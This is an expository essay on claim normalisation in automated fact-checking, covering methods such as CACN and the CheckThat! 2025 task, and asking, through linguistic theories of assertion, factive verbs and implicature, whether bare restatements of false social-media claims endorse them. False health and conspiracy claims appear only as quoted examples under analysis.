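# Whether language models report or endorse the false social-media claims they restate

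## How posts become summaries and normalised claims

Language models can restate a social-media post in fewer and clearer words. A summary, the most familiar kind of restatement, gives the post's main points. A normalised claim is narrower, consisting of one short, self-contained statement, drawn from the post, that a fact-checker can verify. Researchers use the term "claim normalisation" for writing such statements.

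*From Chaos to Clarity* (Sundriyal, Chakraborty and Nakov, 2023) introduced and named the task of claim normalisation. It was meant to help organisations such as Snopes, Full Fact and PolitiFact, whose staff cannot check posts as fast as people publish them. Before checking a post, a fact-checker has to do the tedious work of extracting one checkable assertion from hashtags, emojis, asides and repeated sentences. Sundriyal and colleagues were wary of automating fact-checking as a whole, but they thought a model could do this part.

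### One post through the pipeline

Their example is a post whose author describes cyanocobalamin as a synthetic form of vitamin B12 and advises, "If you're on B12 supplements, throw them away." The warning is false, and fact-checkers see similar ones every day.

Someone first has to decide whether the post contains a claim worth checking, a property researchers call check-worthiness. A post that urges people to throw away their vitamins is highly check-worthy. The next step is to normalise the claim. The fact-checkers who dealt with this post reduced it to "Cyanocobalamin, the most common form of Vitamin B12, is toxic." The normalised claim omits the post's advice and is a bare restatement, a plain sentence with no speaker and no verdict.

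A fact-checker (or a search program) then uses that sentence to look for earlier fact-checks of the same claim. Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026) point out in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* that false claims keep reappearing in new wording. Finding a match may save the rest of the work. If there is no match, the fact-checker gathers evidence, reaches a verdict and writes an article explaining why.

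Struß and colleagues list no separate stage for normalisation in the pipeline, while *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* (Pramov, Ma and Patel, 2025) puts it second, straight after the choice of a check-worthy claim. In both accounts the verdict comes late, so when the model writes that cyanocobalamin is toxic, nobody has yet checked whether it is.

Sundriyal and colleagues ran a small test of whether searching with a shorter, normalised claim finds more relevant articles than searching with the original post. They took 35 posts, each with a normalised claim written by a fact-checker, and searched Google once with the post and once with the claim. Three annotators marked each of the top five articles as relevant or not. The first article was relevant for 82% of the posts and 88% of the claims, a gap of about two cases in 35. Over all five articles, the figures were 58% and 69%, which is more persuasive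 evidence that normalising helps. Because fact-checkers wrote the claims, the test supports the use of good normalised claims in general but doesn't show that model-written ones help.

### Normalising and summarising

A summary should cover the key points of a text, while a normalised claim should isolate the assertion that needs checking and make sense to someone who has never seen the post. *TIFIN at CheckThat! 2025* (Sharma, Suneesh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a post about "Bird", where the normalised claim has to make clear that Bird is a scooter company and not an animal. A summary of the B12 post could reasonably mention the author's advice or alarm, but a normalised claim should leave out both.

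In practice, there is little difference between summarising a post and normalising its claim. Anikina, Vykopal and colleagues (2025), in *dfkinit2b at CheckThat! 2025*, tried two prompts on three models. One prompt asked for a normalised claim, the other for a summary in the form of a normalised claim. Both used the same examples and the same guidelines, which were to keep to the most important factual statement, drop what is irrelevant and avoid "opinions, judgments, or speculation". For every model, the two prompts' average scores were within 0.002 of each other. The guidelines seem to matter much more than whether the prompt calls the task summarising or normalising.

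### The fact-checkers' own records

Models learn this task from examples that come largely from a format called ClaimReview. Fact-checkers add a short piece of ClaimReview code to their articles so that search engines can recognise them as fact-checks (Poynter, 2025). They have done this for more than 200,000 fact-checks since 2015, according to Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025).

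The code keeps its information in separate fields. The most important one here is *claimReviewed*, which schema.org, the shared vocabulary for such tags, defines as "A short summary of the specific claims reviewed". The fact-checker's rating goes into another field, and further fields can hold the date and the address where the claim appeared. A ClaimReview record for the B12 post would therefore hold the sentence about toxicity in one field and the word "false" in another, so anyone who copied only the first would restate the claim without its rating.

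Sundriyal and colleagues built their dataset, CLAN, from such records. They collected 22,405 fact-checks through Google's Fact Check Explorer and took the one-sentence title of each. From a separate set of 44,478 ClaimReview entries, they kept the 22,428 that had a field for the item under review and followed the links to the posts. They could not use most of this material because many posts had vanished from the web, many others contained only pictures or video, and they wanted English text. They ended with 6,388 pairs of a post and a normalised claim. On average, the claim was a little over a third as long as the post. For the 453 pairs in the test set, they chose posts that had normalised claims from two fact-checkers.

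Researchers use these human versions as reference claims for scoring a model's output. Sundriyal and colleagues see a protection against bias in the fact that no annotator wrote them for this purpose, but it also means that the models learn newsroom habits. The same researchers concede that each organisation has its own editorial rules. In some pairs, the fact-checker's sentence makes a stronger claim than the post.

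### CACN, the 2023 method

To write the normalised claims, Sundriyal and colleagues proposed CACN (Check-worthiness Aware Claim Normalization), which prompts a general-purpose model without training it for the task. They used GPT-3 (text-davinci-003), which is many generations behind the models of late 2026. The prompt contains a task description, some worked examples, the new post and an instruction to reason step by step before answering.

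1. The model picks out the central claim of the post.
2. It considers whether that claim is self-contained and verifiable, as opposed to an opinion or no claim at all.
3. It estimates how likely the claim is to be false.
4. It weighs whether the claim is worth checking, given the public interest in it and the harm it could do.
5. It writes the normalised claim.

Check-worthiness is usually used to rate claims that have already been found. CACN uses it to find the claim in a post, an idea Sundriyal and colleagues call "reverse check-worthiness". The third step is unusual in that the model should favour assertions that "have a higher likelihood of being false". The B12 post shows why a fact-checker would want this. It contains the true assertion that cyanocobalamin is a synthetic form of the vitamin, which is not worth the time to check, and the false assertion that it is toxic. Under CACN's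 criteria, the model should choose the toxicity claim because it is false and people may act on it.

CACN makes the model estimate in its reasoning how likely a claim is to be false, then choose the likely falsehood as its output. One post in the test set went from masks to George Floyd's last words to the conclusion that neither Floyd nor the virus had ever existed. CACN's output was "George Floyd and Covid never existed." This succeeds as a normalised claim because it is short, clear, and very close to the fact-checker's own version, but it leaves out the model's estimate that the claim is likely false.

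### The CheckThat! task of 2025

Two years later, the same three researchers turned claim normalisation into a public competition as part of CheckThat!, a yearly series of shared tasks. In each task, research teams build systems for the same fact-checking problem and the organisers score them on the same data. In *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 2 on Claim Normalization* (2025), Sundriyal, Chakraborty and Nakov report 18 teams and 1,226 valid submissions. Teams received training data for thirteen of the twenty languages, including English, Arabic, Hindi and Polish. For the other seven, including Dutch, Korean and Bengali, they received only test posts. The organisers ranked entries by METEOR, which measures how closely an output's wording matches the reference claim.

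The organisers' dataset, mCLAN, combines CLAN with three other collections of fact-checked posts and holds 28,012 pairs of posts and reference claims, nearly half of them in English. The organisers asked native speakers to review fifty random examples per language, or used machine translation where they could not find a speaker. The teams still found pairs that no system could get right. Pramov and colleagues cite a post that mostly begs people to share a video. Its reference claim is about a radio station in Spain that broadcasts healing verses in Sanskrit, presumably because the fact-checker had watched the video. Sharma and colleagues found a remark about health workers carrying bodies with one hand, paired with the claim that "Authorities planted empty body bags in 'fake' pandemic plot".

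Pramov and colleagues also found identical posts with different reference claims. One long post about Mike Pence's Twitter account appears twice. The first reference claim begins "Says Mike Pence changed", which hints at a speaker. The second states outright that Pence unfollowed the president and changed his banner. Nothing in the post explains the difference, which looks like a matter of house style, and a model trained on both gets no consistent rule for whether to attribute the claim.

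Most teams fine-tuned a model, meaning they trained it further on the pairs of posts and claims. Some used older models built to turn one text into another, such as BART and T5, while others used general chat models such as Qwen and Llama. Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on English pairs to which they had added answers to the reporter's questions (who, what, where, when, why and how), so that the model would work through these before writing the claim. The OpenFact team had a model draft up to three candidate claims, criticise them and revise them accordingly. A language model acting as a judge then chose among them.

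The two teams with the most first places used simpler methods. Pramov and colleagues compared each new post with all the posts in the training and development data. If the closest existing post was similar enough, their program returned the claim that a fact-checker had already written for that post. Otherwise, it prompted GPT-4o-mini with a CACN-style instruction and the three most similar posts and their claims as examples. This approach came first in seven of the thirteen languages with training data. In some languages, Anikina and colleagues took the outputs of their five best methods for that language and kept the claim closest in meaning to the average of the five. In others, they used a single prompted or fine-tuned model. They came first in thirteen of the twenty languages.

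The prompts largely determine what a normalised claim can contain. Pramov and colleagues required a single sentence with "no prefatory phrases such as 'the central claim is'", and told the model to give its best version of an ambiguous post "without indicating that more context is needed". Anikina and colleagues ruled out opinions, rhetorical questions and unnecessary context, and asked for the claim alone, with no explanation. These instructions make sense when a program will score the output, but they leave very little room for an opening such as "The post claims that" or for any sign of doubt.

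### Normalisation in 2026

The 2026 edition of CheckThat! has no normalisation task. Struß and colleagues instead added a task at the end of the fact-checking pipeline, in which systems write the full fact-checking article from a claim, its verdict and the evidence. Other systems now use normalisation as a component. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) applies it to citation checking, on the grounds that rewriting a text to suit the next step has already worked in several other tasks.

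*VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for automated fact-checking, built from ClaimReview records with hardly any human help. The fifth of the seven stages in building it is normalisation. The claim text in the records was often unusable because sentences broke off, gave away the verdict, or contained what the researchers call "unnecessary information", such as the words "Social media posts claiming..." The researchers therefore had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite the claims, about 72,000 in total, using the fact-checking article and details such as the claimant's name. In a further round of checks, models removed 480 claims because they revealed the verdict, lacked a necessary picture or video, or were longer than 70 words.

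A benchmark should leave the verdict out of the claim, because the verdict is the answer being tested. But Rothermel and colleagues treat as padding the phrase that marks the sentence as someone else's claim.

Another difficulty was that only about 0.3% of ClaimReview records yield a claim that is acceptable as presented. The standard is strict, since a true statement fails if it lacks crucial context, and posts that nobody had selected for checking would include a far higher share of true claims. But a test in which nearly every answer is "false" is useless, so the researchers had models write corrected versions of about 32,000 claims and discarded the versions that did not read like something people would share. In the finished benchmark, false and corrected claims are meant to look alike.

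### Who reads the result

Sundriyal and colleagues designed the task for fact-checkers, who know that a normalised claim still needs checking and can usually open the post. Normalised claims also go into search indexes. Fact Check Explorer and the Google *Fact Check Tools API* behind it let people and programs look up existing fact-checks, and matching one claim to another doesn't depend on whether anybody believes either. Many normalised claims go straight to other models, which receive them with evidence and return a verdict.

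The public reads them too. For years, Google search results could show a fact-check's claim and conclusion together, and Full Fact cites a figure of over 120 million views in the European Union in six months of 2024. In June 2025, Google (2025) announced that it would phase out this display, saying that people did not use it much, but would leave other uses of the format unchanged. According to Full Fact, the plainer results that replaced it omit the conclusion. Sundriyal and colleagues suggested in 2023 that their model could interest the general public as well as professionals.

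A member of the public may read "Cyanocobalamin, the most common form of Vitamin B12, is toxic" without seeing the original post or the fact-checker's verdict, or knowing that the sentence was once in a fact-checker's queue. The post is false. Has this reader been told that somebody calls the vitamin toxic, or that it is toxic?

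## The difference between reporting a claim and asserting it

Philosophers of language distinguish a sentence's content, which is what it means, from its force, which is what its writer does with it. Charles Sanders Peirce, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, observed that people can affirm, deny, doubt or ask about the same proposition. Someone who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" uses the words "it is raining" but leaves open whether it is.

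An author can therefore repeat a false claim word for word without asserting it. For example, one person may write the false sentence "Root canal treatment causes cancer" to warn patients, another to refute it, and a third to record that it appears on a clinic's website.

### Using words and mentioning them

"Jim went to Paris" uses a name to talk about a man, while "'Jim' has three letters" mentions the name to talk about the word itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) gives both examples and adds that philosophers still disagree about how to distinguish use from mention in general. Quotation marks aren't a reliable test, because writers often use italics instead, or nothing at all.

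Reporters can pass on what someone said in several ways. In direct quotation they repeat the wording: A clinic said, "Root canal treatment causes cancer." In indirect quotation they give only the content: A clinic said that root canal treatment causes cancer. Newspapers often mix the two: A clinic said that root canal treatment "causes cancer". Here the writer uses the last two words to convey what the clinic said, and the quotation marks show that those words are the clinic's own. The reader has to guess whether the marks also signal doubt.

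Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, applied the distinction to false and hateful posts. Counterspeech mentions a false or hateful claim in order to oppose it, as in their example "The claim that the vaccine is an experimental gene therapy is inaccurate." On average, the longest run of words that a reply shared with the post it answered was about three and a half words, so a filter that looks for the offending phrase will catch both the post and the reply. The language models they tested often confused the two as well. Their definition of mention includes words that a writer attributes to somebody else, with or without quotation marks, so "A clinic claims that root canal treatment causes cancer" is a mention.

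Mentioning a claim is different from declining to endorse it. Gligorić and colleagues say that neither using nor mentioning a statement necessarily commits the writer to its truth. In one of their examples, a post's author reports that Chief Justice Mogoeng of South Africa calls the COVID vaccine "satanic" and a plot to alter DNA, then refers to "these delusions". The researchers list the post as a use of misinformation, but its author attributes the idea to the judge and rejects it, so in terms of endorsement the post belongs with the counterspeech.

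### What an author is committed to

In *The definition of assertion*, Marsili (2024) defines asserting something as uttering words with that content, thereby presenting it as true and becoming committed to it. This commitment has two parts. The speaker is accountable, meaning that others are entitled to criticise him if the claim turns out to be false. He also has "discursive responsibility": if someone fairly asks "Is that true?", he has to give reasons, refer the questioner to whoever told him, or take the claim back.

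Speakers who can be blamed for a false claim don't always have to defend it when challenged, and some who must defend a claim can't be blamed if it is false. In one of Marsili's examples, a man at a work dinner says of two absent colleagues, "I bet that they are in bed together right at this moment", although he knows that both have dull reasons for being away. If someone asks how he knows, he can reply that he was only guessing, but his colleagues may still blame him for the insinuation. A debater who agrees to defend an absurd thesis must answer challenges, but nobody can fairly blame her if the thesis is false.

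Marsili also argues that anonymous posters are committed to what they assert. They may be impossible to find, but anyone who found them would be entitled to blame them. The same reasoning applies to a summary with no byline. Not knowing the author makes its sentences harder to challenge, but doesn't stop them from being assertions.

A language model fits this account awkwardly because it is unclear what sanctioning one would mean, though the company or newsroom that publishes its output can answer for it. For restatements, the more useful part of Marsili's definition is "presenting as true", because we can look for that in the text without first deciding who is to blame. But the phrase also has a weak sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares to an obsolete label on a bottle, whose words are still legible although nobody is applying them to the contents. Marsili's challenge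 is a good practical check. Whoever put the sentence forward has presented the claim as true if it is fair to ask them, "How do you know that root canals cause cancer?"

Assertion is explicit by definition, but people also commit themselves to things they only take for granted, so endorsement has to cover both. A restatement endorses a claim when its author, speaking for themselves, asserts or presupposes the claim.

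### Verbs that imply truth

Presupposition matters most in the choice of reporting verb. *Fact* (Kiparsky and Kiparsky, 1970), the classic treatment in linguistics, calls a verb factive if a speaker who uses it presupposes that the clause after it is true. "Regret" is factive, because anyone who says "I regret that it is raining" takes the rain for granted. "Claim", "allege", "assert" and "maintain" are non-factive. A grammatical test is that factive verbs usually allow "the fact that" after them. We can say that a clinic ignored the fact that it had lost patients, but not that it "claimed the fact that" it had.

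The best-known sign of a presupposition is that it survives when the sentence is negated. "The clinic did not reveal that root canal treatment causes cancer" still presupposes that the treatment causes cancer, and so sounds like an accusation of a cover-up. If "claim" replaces "reveal", the sentence no longer implies that the treatment causes cancer. The presupposition also survives in a question. Someone who answers "no" to "Did the clinic reveal that root canal treatment causes cancer?" denies only that the clinic revealed it and leaves the falsehood unchallenged. Kiparsky and Kiparsky note that a presupposition has to be denied explicitly, which here means objecting to the word "reveal" because root canal treatment doesn't cause cancer.

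They also hold that presuppositions belong to the speaker of the whole sentence. So when a model writes "A clinic reveals that root canal treatment causes cancer", the implication that the claim is true comes from the restatement, even though it names the clinic and even if the clinic itself wrote only "we believe".

A writer can also attribute a claim and assert it in the same sentence, as in "The clinic is right that root canal treatment causes cancer." "Be right" isn't factive, because the implication disappears under negation, but in a positive sentence it plainly endorses the claim. *Experimental paradigms*, an online description of experiments on twenty such expressions, groups "be right" with "demonstrate" as non-factive but veridical, meaning that the positive sentence implies that the following clause is true. It lists "reveal", "discover" and "know" as standard factives, "say" and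 "suggest" as ordinary non-factives, and "announce", "admit", "confirm" and "prove" among the verbs that are only optionally factive.

The optional verbs fit poorly into a two-way division, and later evidence weakens the division further. In *Are there factive predicates?*, Degen and Tonhauser report six experiments that gave little support for a sharp line between factive and non-factive verbs. The factive verbs also differed from one another more than linguists had assumed. Kiparsky and Kiparsky, who had described the speech of one of the pair, admitted in 1970 that some English speakers did not make many of their distinctions. Reporting verbs are better placed on a scale, where "reveals" implies more strongly than "claims" that a claim is true, and a verb like "confirms" has to be judged in its sentence.

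### One false sentence in eight forms

The table arranges eight versions of the root canal claim, roughly from full commitment to its truth down to full commitment to its falsity.

| Form | What the author is committed to | What a reader may infer |
|---|---|---|
| **Bare:** "Root canal treatment causes cancer." | The claim is true. | The author has grounds for it. |
| **Presupposing phrase:** "The cancer risk of root canals alarms patients." | There is such a risk, and patients are alarmed by it. | The risk is old news; only the alarm is new. |
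| **Factive verb:** "A clinic reveals that root canal treatment causes cancer." | The claim is true, and the clinic has made it known. | Someone had been hiding a fact. |
| **Hedge:** "Root canal treatment may cause cancer." | The treatment could cause cancer. | There is some evidence, so it is safer to avoid the treatment. |
| **Question:** "Does root canal treatment cause cancer?" | Neither answer. | Experts have not settled the matter. |
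| **Non-factive verb:** "A clinic claims that root canal treatment causes cancer." | The clinic made the claim. | Either the clinic should know, or the author has doubts. |
| **Rejection in the verb phrase:** "A clinic falsely claims that root canal treatment causes cancer." | The clinic made the claim, and it is false. | The clinic is wrong or dishonest. |
| **Report with correction:** "A clinic claims that root canal treatment causes cancer. It does not." | The clinic made the claim, and it is false. | The same, for anyone who reads both sentences. |

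A plain declarative sentence without attribution is the ordinary way to assert something, but its grammar doesn't guarantee that the speaker is asserting it. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that no conventional sign could mark a sentence as an assertion, because people would use the same sign in jokes, lies and plays. An actor who says "I'm in the biology department" on stage isn't telling the audience where he works. Outside such settings, readers have little reason to take a plain declarative sentence as anything but a statement of fact.

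The presupposing phrase is the easiest of the eight to miss. "The cancer risk of root canals does not alarm patients" has no clause stating that root canals cause cancer, so a search for the complete claim would miss it, yet the sentence implies the risk just as strongly. Robert Stalnaker's model of conversation, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains why this works so well. In that model, speakers presuppose what is in the common ground, which is what everyone in the conversation already accepts. The sentence therefore presents the risk as undisputed, even to a reader who has never heard of it, and leaves only patients' feelings open for discussion.

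An author who hedges makes a weaker claim but is still the one making it. Marsili contrasts "Luca kissed Mara" with "I guess that Luca kissed Mara". It is fair to ask the guesser why he thinks so, but odd to ask whether he really knows. "May cause" weakens a claim less than "I guess" does, partly because it has two meanings. It can mean that, for all anyone knows, root canals cause cancer, or that they cause cancer in some patients, as a leaflet might warn that a drug may cause drowsiness. On the second reading, the author asserts a causal link and hedges only about how often it operates. On either reading, the sentence doesn't attribute the claim to a clinic, so the author alone is responsible for it.

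Someone who sincerely asks a yes-or-no question isn't committed to either answer, although a reader may take the question as evidence that the claim is worth asking about. But someone who asks "Why does root canal treatment cause cancer?" assumes that it does and asks for the mechanism. Rhetorical questions have the force of assertions, so "Isn't it obvious that root canals cause cancer?" belongs near the top of the table.

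### Endorsement by omission

A writer who says "A clinic claims that root canal treatment causes cancer" vouches only that the clinic made the claim. Readers usually want to know whether the treatment does cause cancer, and they may draw conclusions from the writer's silence about it. Paul Grice's theory of implicature describes how they do this. An implicature is something a speaker conveys without saying it, because the listener assumes the speaker is trying to be helpful. If someone asks where John spends the summer and gets the answer "Somewhere in Canada", she concludes that the other person doesn't know where in Canada, because anyone who knew would have said.

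By the same reasoning, a helpful author who knew that the clinic was wrong would have said so. When the author doesn't, a reader may conclude that the author doesn't know, or that the author sees nothing wrong with the claim. People who complain that a report endorses a falsehood by omission have the second conclusion in mind. How reasonable that conclusion is depends on the setting. A list of claims waiting for a fact-checker normally doesn't say whether they are true, so readers can't infer anything from the omission. But in an answer to the question "Are root canals safe?", repeating the clinic's claim without comment is close to a warning.

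Buchanan and Schiller (2023) observe that a person who asserts something is sometimes responsible for more than the literal meaning of the words, and sometimes for less. That seems right for attributed claims, so an author can mislead with a sentence that endorses nothing. Still, failing to say that a claim is false is different from endorsing it, because an implicature is easy to withdraw. An author can add "but this is wrong" to "A clinic claims that root canal treatment causes cancer" without contradicting herself, but adding it to "Root canal treatment causes cancer" or "A clinic reveals that root canal treatment causes cancer" produces nonsense. A workable test for endorsement is therefore to add an explicit denial of the claim and see whether the result is still coherent.

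Rejecting a claim is also an assertion because, as Marsili points out, to deny something is in effect to assert its negation. Someone who writes "A clinic falsely claims" must therefore be ready to defend the view that root canals do not cause cancer, and can be blamed if it turns out that they do. This is one reason a cautious writer may prefer the bare "claims". Corrections also vary in strength. "It does not" rejects the claim, while "Other dentists disagree" reports a second opinion without committing the writer to either view.

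### Belief and persuasion

People can assert what they don't believe. A liar who tells patients that root canals cause cancer asserts the claim, and is committed to it, as fully as someone who believes it. So whether a restatement endorses a claim is a separate question from whether the model "believes" it, if models believe anything. A model following the CACN method could rate the root canal claim as almost certainly false and still endorse it by outputting "Root canal treatment causes cancer".

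Asserting a claim is also different from persuading someone of it. J. L. Austin, who founded the theory of speech acts, distinguished what speakers do in saying something, such as asserting or warning, from what they bring about by saying it, such as convincing or frightening. Those effects depend on the audience. Somebody can repeat an assertion with no hope of convincing anyone, and it is still an assertion. A reader can also come to believe a claim that the author rejected. A patient may skim "A clinic falsely claims that root canal treatment causes cancer", remember the clinic and the cancer but not the word "falsely", and cancel her appointment. This is a bad outcome, and a writer who could foresee it should perhaps have chosen other words, but counting misled patients would measure persuasion, not what the text endorsed.

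### Hard cases

Suppose a post reads, "Sure, root canals give you cancer. And fillings give you leprosy." On the older theory of irony, the author means the opposite of the literal words. *Irony and the Use-Mention Distinction* (Sperber and Wilson, 1981) proposed instead that irony is "echoic mention". *Test of the Mention Theory of Irony* (Jorgensen, Miller and Sperber, 1984) explains that the ironist mentions the literal meaning, rather than just a word such as "Jim", and expresses an attitude towards it. The two theories make different predictions because only the mention theory requires something to echo. It suits this case well, because the post is funny only to readers who have met people saying such things in earnest.

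On either theory, the author has not asserted that root canals cause cancer. If a model restates the post as "Root canal treatment causes cancer", it endorses a claim that the author mocked. "The post claims that root canal treatment causes cancer" endorses nothing, but it is still inaccurate because the post makes no such claim.

Someone who writes "People are saying that root canals cause cancer" does not count as endorsing the claim, because he could add "but they are wrong" without contradicting himself. Marsili allows speakers to meet a challenge by referring to the person whose word they relied on, but "people" doesn't identify anyone the challenger could ask. The writer has therefore spread the idea without having to answer "How do you know?" If he knew it was false, his readers are entitled to hold that against him, even though he didn't endorse it.

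A headline reads "Root canals cause cancer", and the first paragraph begins, "That is the message of a clinic in Ohio." Whether the author has asserted the headline depends on how much text counts as one utterance. The writer of the sentence about umbrella salesmen does not assert "it is raining", and one could argue that the headline is likewise only part of a longer report. That argument works for someone who has the whole page, but most people who see a headline in a feed or search results have only the headline, and for them it is a bare assertion. Restatements also circulate without their surrounding text, so it makes sense to judge each one by what its reader receives.

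When a clinic has said that root canal treatment causes cancer, the summary "A clinic says that root canal treatment causes cancer" is true even though the claim is false, because the summary asserts only that the clinic said so. If the clinic had said only that some patients worry about cancer, the summary would be false, and its author would be responsible to the clinic for the error. If the summary used "reveals" instead of "says", it would be false even though the clinic made the claim, because a clinic can't reveal something that isn't so, and the writer would have to change the verb to make the sentence true.

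## Whether a bare normalised claim endorses what it states

"Root canal treatment causes cancer" is a reference claim from CLAN. It is worded as an assertion, but a fact-checker wrote it, and it would be strange to accuse that person of spreading misinformation. The obvious defence is that a normalised claim comes with a context that cancels the assertion, as a stage does for an actor's lines.

### The argument from context

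Spelled out, the defence has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A normalised claim is an object to be checked.
2. The people who read it know this.
3. Anyone who shows readers a sentence under a label that they understand to mean "to be checked" is not asserting that sentence.
4. So whoever writes a normalised claim endorses nothing.

The purpose of the task supports the first premise, because someone who picks out a sentence for being probably false is not endorsing it. CACN favours assertions that are likely to be false. Wilder, Kadapala and colleagues (2025), in *UNH at CheckThat! 2025*, likewise had a model score each draft claim from 0 to 10 on how likely it was to be false and how much harm it could do, as part of judging whether it was worth fact-checking.

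The second premise is true of professional fact-checkers, the readers Sundriyal and colleagues mainly had in mind, and of most people who read a finished fact-check. According to Full Fact's *How we fact check*, the organisation puts the claims and its conclusions about them together at the top of each article.

A sample record in Google's guide for publishers, *Fact check (ClaimReview) structured data*, bears on the third premise. Its fields give the claim as "The world is flat", the claimant as the Square World Society, and the rating as "False". By the test of adding an explicit denial, the publisher does not endorse the claim, because the record already contains the denial and still makes sense. A claim still in a queue has no rating, but someone could add "false" to it without contradiction. It would also be odd to ask the publisher, "How do you know that the world is flat?"

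The argument is valid, but only for readers who know what they are looking at, and only while the label stays on. Fact-checkers could avoid the whole problem by writing "A clinic says that" in front of the claim, so their reasons for wanting a bare sentence need explaining before we turn to the cases where those conditions fail.

### Why fact-checkers prefer the bare form

One reason is that many people make the same claim. Full Fact's *Reuse of Fact Checks*, a set of technical notes, discusses such repeated claims and proposes giving every claim its own identifier. That is easier if the claim's wording doesn't change with the speaker. To match "A clinic in Ohio says that root canals cause cancer" with "My dentist's brother says that root canals cause cancer", a program has to ignore who is speaking.

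Another reason to leave the attribution out of the claim is space. Google recommends fewer than 75 characters for the claim, to fit on a phone screen, and "Social media posts claim that" would take up two fifths of that. Google does require publishers to attribute the claim clearly to a source outside their own website, but they can do this in another field, as the Google News Initiative's *Google Fact Check* teaches.

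Full Fact's training for users of its WordPress plugin defines the claim as "the claim you're checking" and gives almost no guidance on how to word it. Full Fact gives more guidance on how to name the claimant. For a viral post with no clear source, it suggests entering "Viral social media post" and warns against "Facebook", which would imply that the company made the claim. Fact-checkers evidently expect readers to infer from this entry who made the claim.

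Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) gave much more detailed instructions to the annotators of AVeriTeC, their dataset of 4,568 real claims that 50 organisations had checked. Annotators had to delete unnecessary quotation marks and references to a speaker, so that "Says 'Monica Lewinsky Found Dead' in a burglary" became "Monica Lewinsky found dead in a burglary". They also had to turn questions into statements. The speaker's name went into a separate field. The exception, roughly one claim in ten, was any claim about whether somebody had really said the words. When in doubt, annotators had to keep the original wording.

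In the same project, researchers had a language model suggest search questions for finding evidence. They got the best results with a somewhat hostile prompt that began "Outrageously", named the speaker, gave the claim and then introduced a list of criticisms. The indignant tone was crucial for finding useful pages that a search for the claim alone had missed. So the bare sentence isn't the best input for every step of fact-checking, but its advantage is that a program can add the speaker when needed, provided somebody has kept the speaker's name.

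The success of rewriting in other tasks, which *Understanding before verifying* cites, is also no reason to prefer bare sentences, because a rewritten sentence can name a speaker and still stand on its own.

### What happens to a verdict when a claim gains a hedge

In *On Fact and Frequency*, van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025) reworded false claims to express uncertainty, and models stopped calling them false in about 25% of cases. This is the best evidence that a checker should receive the claim without any framing.

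The researchers asked GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V2 whether each of 211 false statements about the climate was true or false. For each model, they kept only the statements it had called false, which left 181, 136 and 110 respectively. Another model then reworded each statement in six ways, and the researchers checked the results by hand. Two of the six expressed possibility or probability, with words such as "may". The others made the statement conditional, turned it into a question, credited it to vague, unnamed authorities, or presented it as a belief ("It is believed that..."). The three models judged every version five times, and the researchers used the majority answer.

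Presenting the statement as a belief changed about half of the verdicts. The other five rewordings changed between 15% and 33%, depending on the model, and the differences among them were mostly not significant.

The 25% is not an error rate. As van de Sande and colleagues point out, "Some people believe the earth is flat" is true. They take no position on what a model should answer. They counted every answer other than "false" as a change, even when the model only repeated the question. Because they had kept only statements that the models called false, answers could change in only one direction. They didn't test a neutral paraphrase, so some of the 25% may be due to the rewording itself rather than to uncertainty. The models were also small and far weaker than those of late 2026.

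The researchers also asked each model to estimate, on a scale of 1 to 100, how often people make a given type of statement. A model was more likely to have changed its verdict from "false" when its estimate was higher, though the correlation was small. The title refers to this second finding, which the researchers cautiously compare to the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe what they have heard many times.

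In claim normalisation, a fact-checker who wants to know whether root canals cause cancer should ask a model exactly that, because "It is believed that root canals cause cancer" is a claim about what people believe. The experiment didn't test claims attributed to a named speaker, as in "A clinic says that", so the size of the effect for ordinary attribution is unknown. It also concerns what a fact-checker should receive, so it doesn't show how a member of the public would understand the bare sentence.

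### How the label comes off

The second premise is about readers, and the people who write normalised claims don't choose their readers. Researchers and journalists can download fact-check records in bulk as a spreadsheet, according to Duke Reporters' Lab's *What exactly is the Fact-Check Insights dataset?*. Someone who wants to load claims into a search index may keep only the claims column.

Showing the claim to the public is also an expected use of these records. Full Fact's *Basic Usage of Claim Review* recommends keeping the claim short because people who reuse the data will probably want to display it. In its example record, the main claim field reads "Nearly 5 billion plastic straws are currently used in the UK each year." An optional field for longer text has the same sentence with "The Guardian published a claim that" in front. A website that follows the advice will show its visitors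 the version without the attribution.

A model may receive a normalised claim with or without a label marking it as a claim to be checked. A verification prompt supplies that label by asking the model whether the statement is true. A chatbot that finds the same sentence in an index while answering a question about dental treatment would have no such instruction, so the sentence would look like any other information.

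Models often label a claim as a claim without being asked. Wilder and colleagues told theirs to leave out phrases such as "The main claim is...", but the Llama models in particular often included them anyway. A DeepSeek model that they had fine-tuned produced "The essential primary claim is that trophy hunting is horrific." The researchers treated these openings as clutter, which is reasonable if a fact-checker already knows that every line is a claim. But this is also the only kind of label that stays with the sentence when someone copies it elsewhere. A person can write "The main claim is that root canals cause cancer, but this is wrong" without contradicting themselves, so the labelled sentence doesn't endorse the claim, even on its own.

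A defender of the argument can reply that whoever removes the label is to blame, not whoever wrote the sentence. That seems right for a fact-checker who filled in a form properly in 2019, but less convincing for a developer who builds a system to produce unlabelled sentences and knows that websites will display them. Whoever is to blame, a reader who sees only "Root canal treatment causes cancer" is reading an assertion.

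### Prompts that ask for a headline

The first premise is also weaker than it looks, because some developers ask models for more than something to check. In one of their prompts, Wilder and colleagues told the model to write in the style of a caption or the "headline of a news bulletin". News bulletins tell people what has happened. CheckThat AI's *What is Claim Normalization?*, the documentation for a working fact-checking tool, contains nearly the same instruction, so the instruction is not limited to a competition entry. The documentation gives "Gargling water can protect against coronavirus" as an example of a good result.

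Wilder and colleagues' prompt also includes an instruction to reflect any hedges in the post. One of its five worked examples names a speaker. The sample answer in that example credits "St. Austin University North Carolina" with the finding that eating vaginal fluid makes people immune to cancer. The poster had asserted this outright, then cited the university's scientists in support. The example moves the claim from an anonymous poster to an institution, perhaps because another instruction requires the model to keep every name. This attribution makes the claim sound better supported than "a post claims" would.

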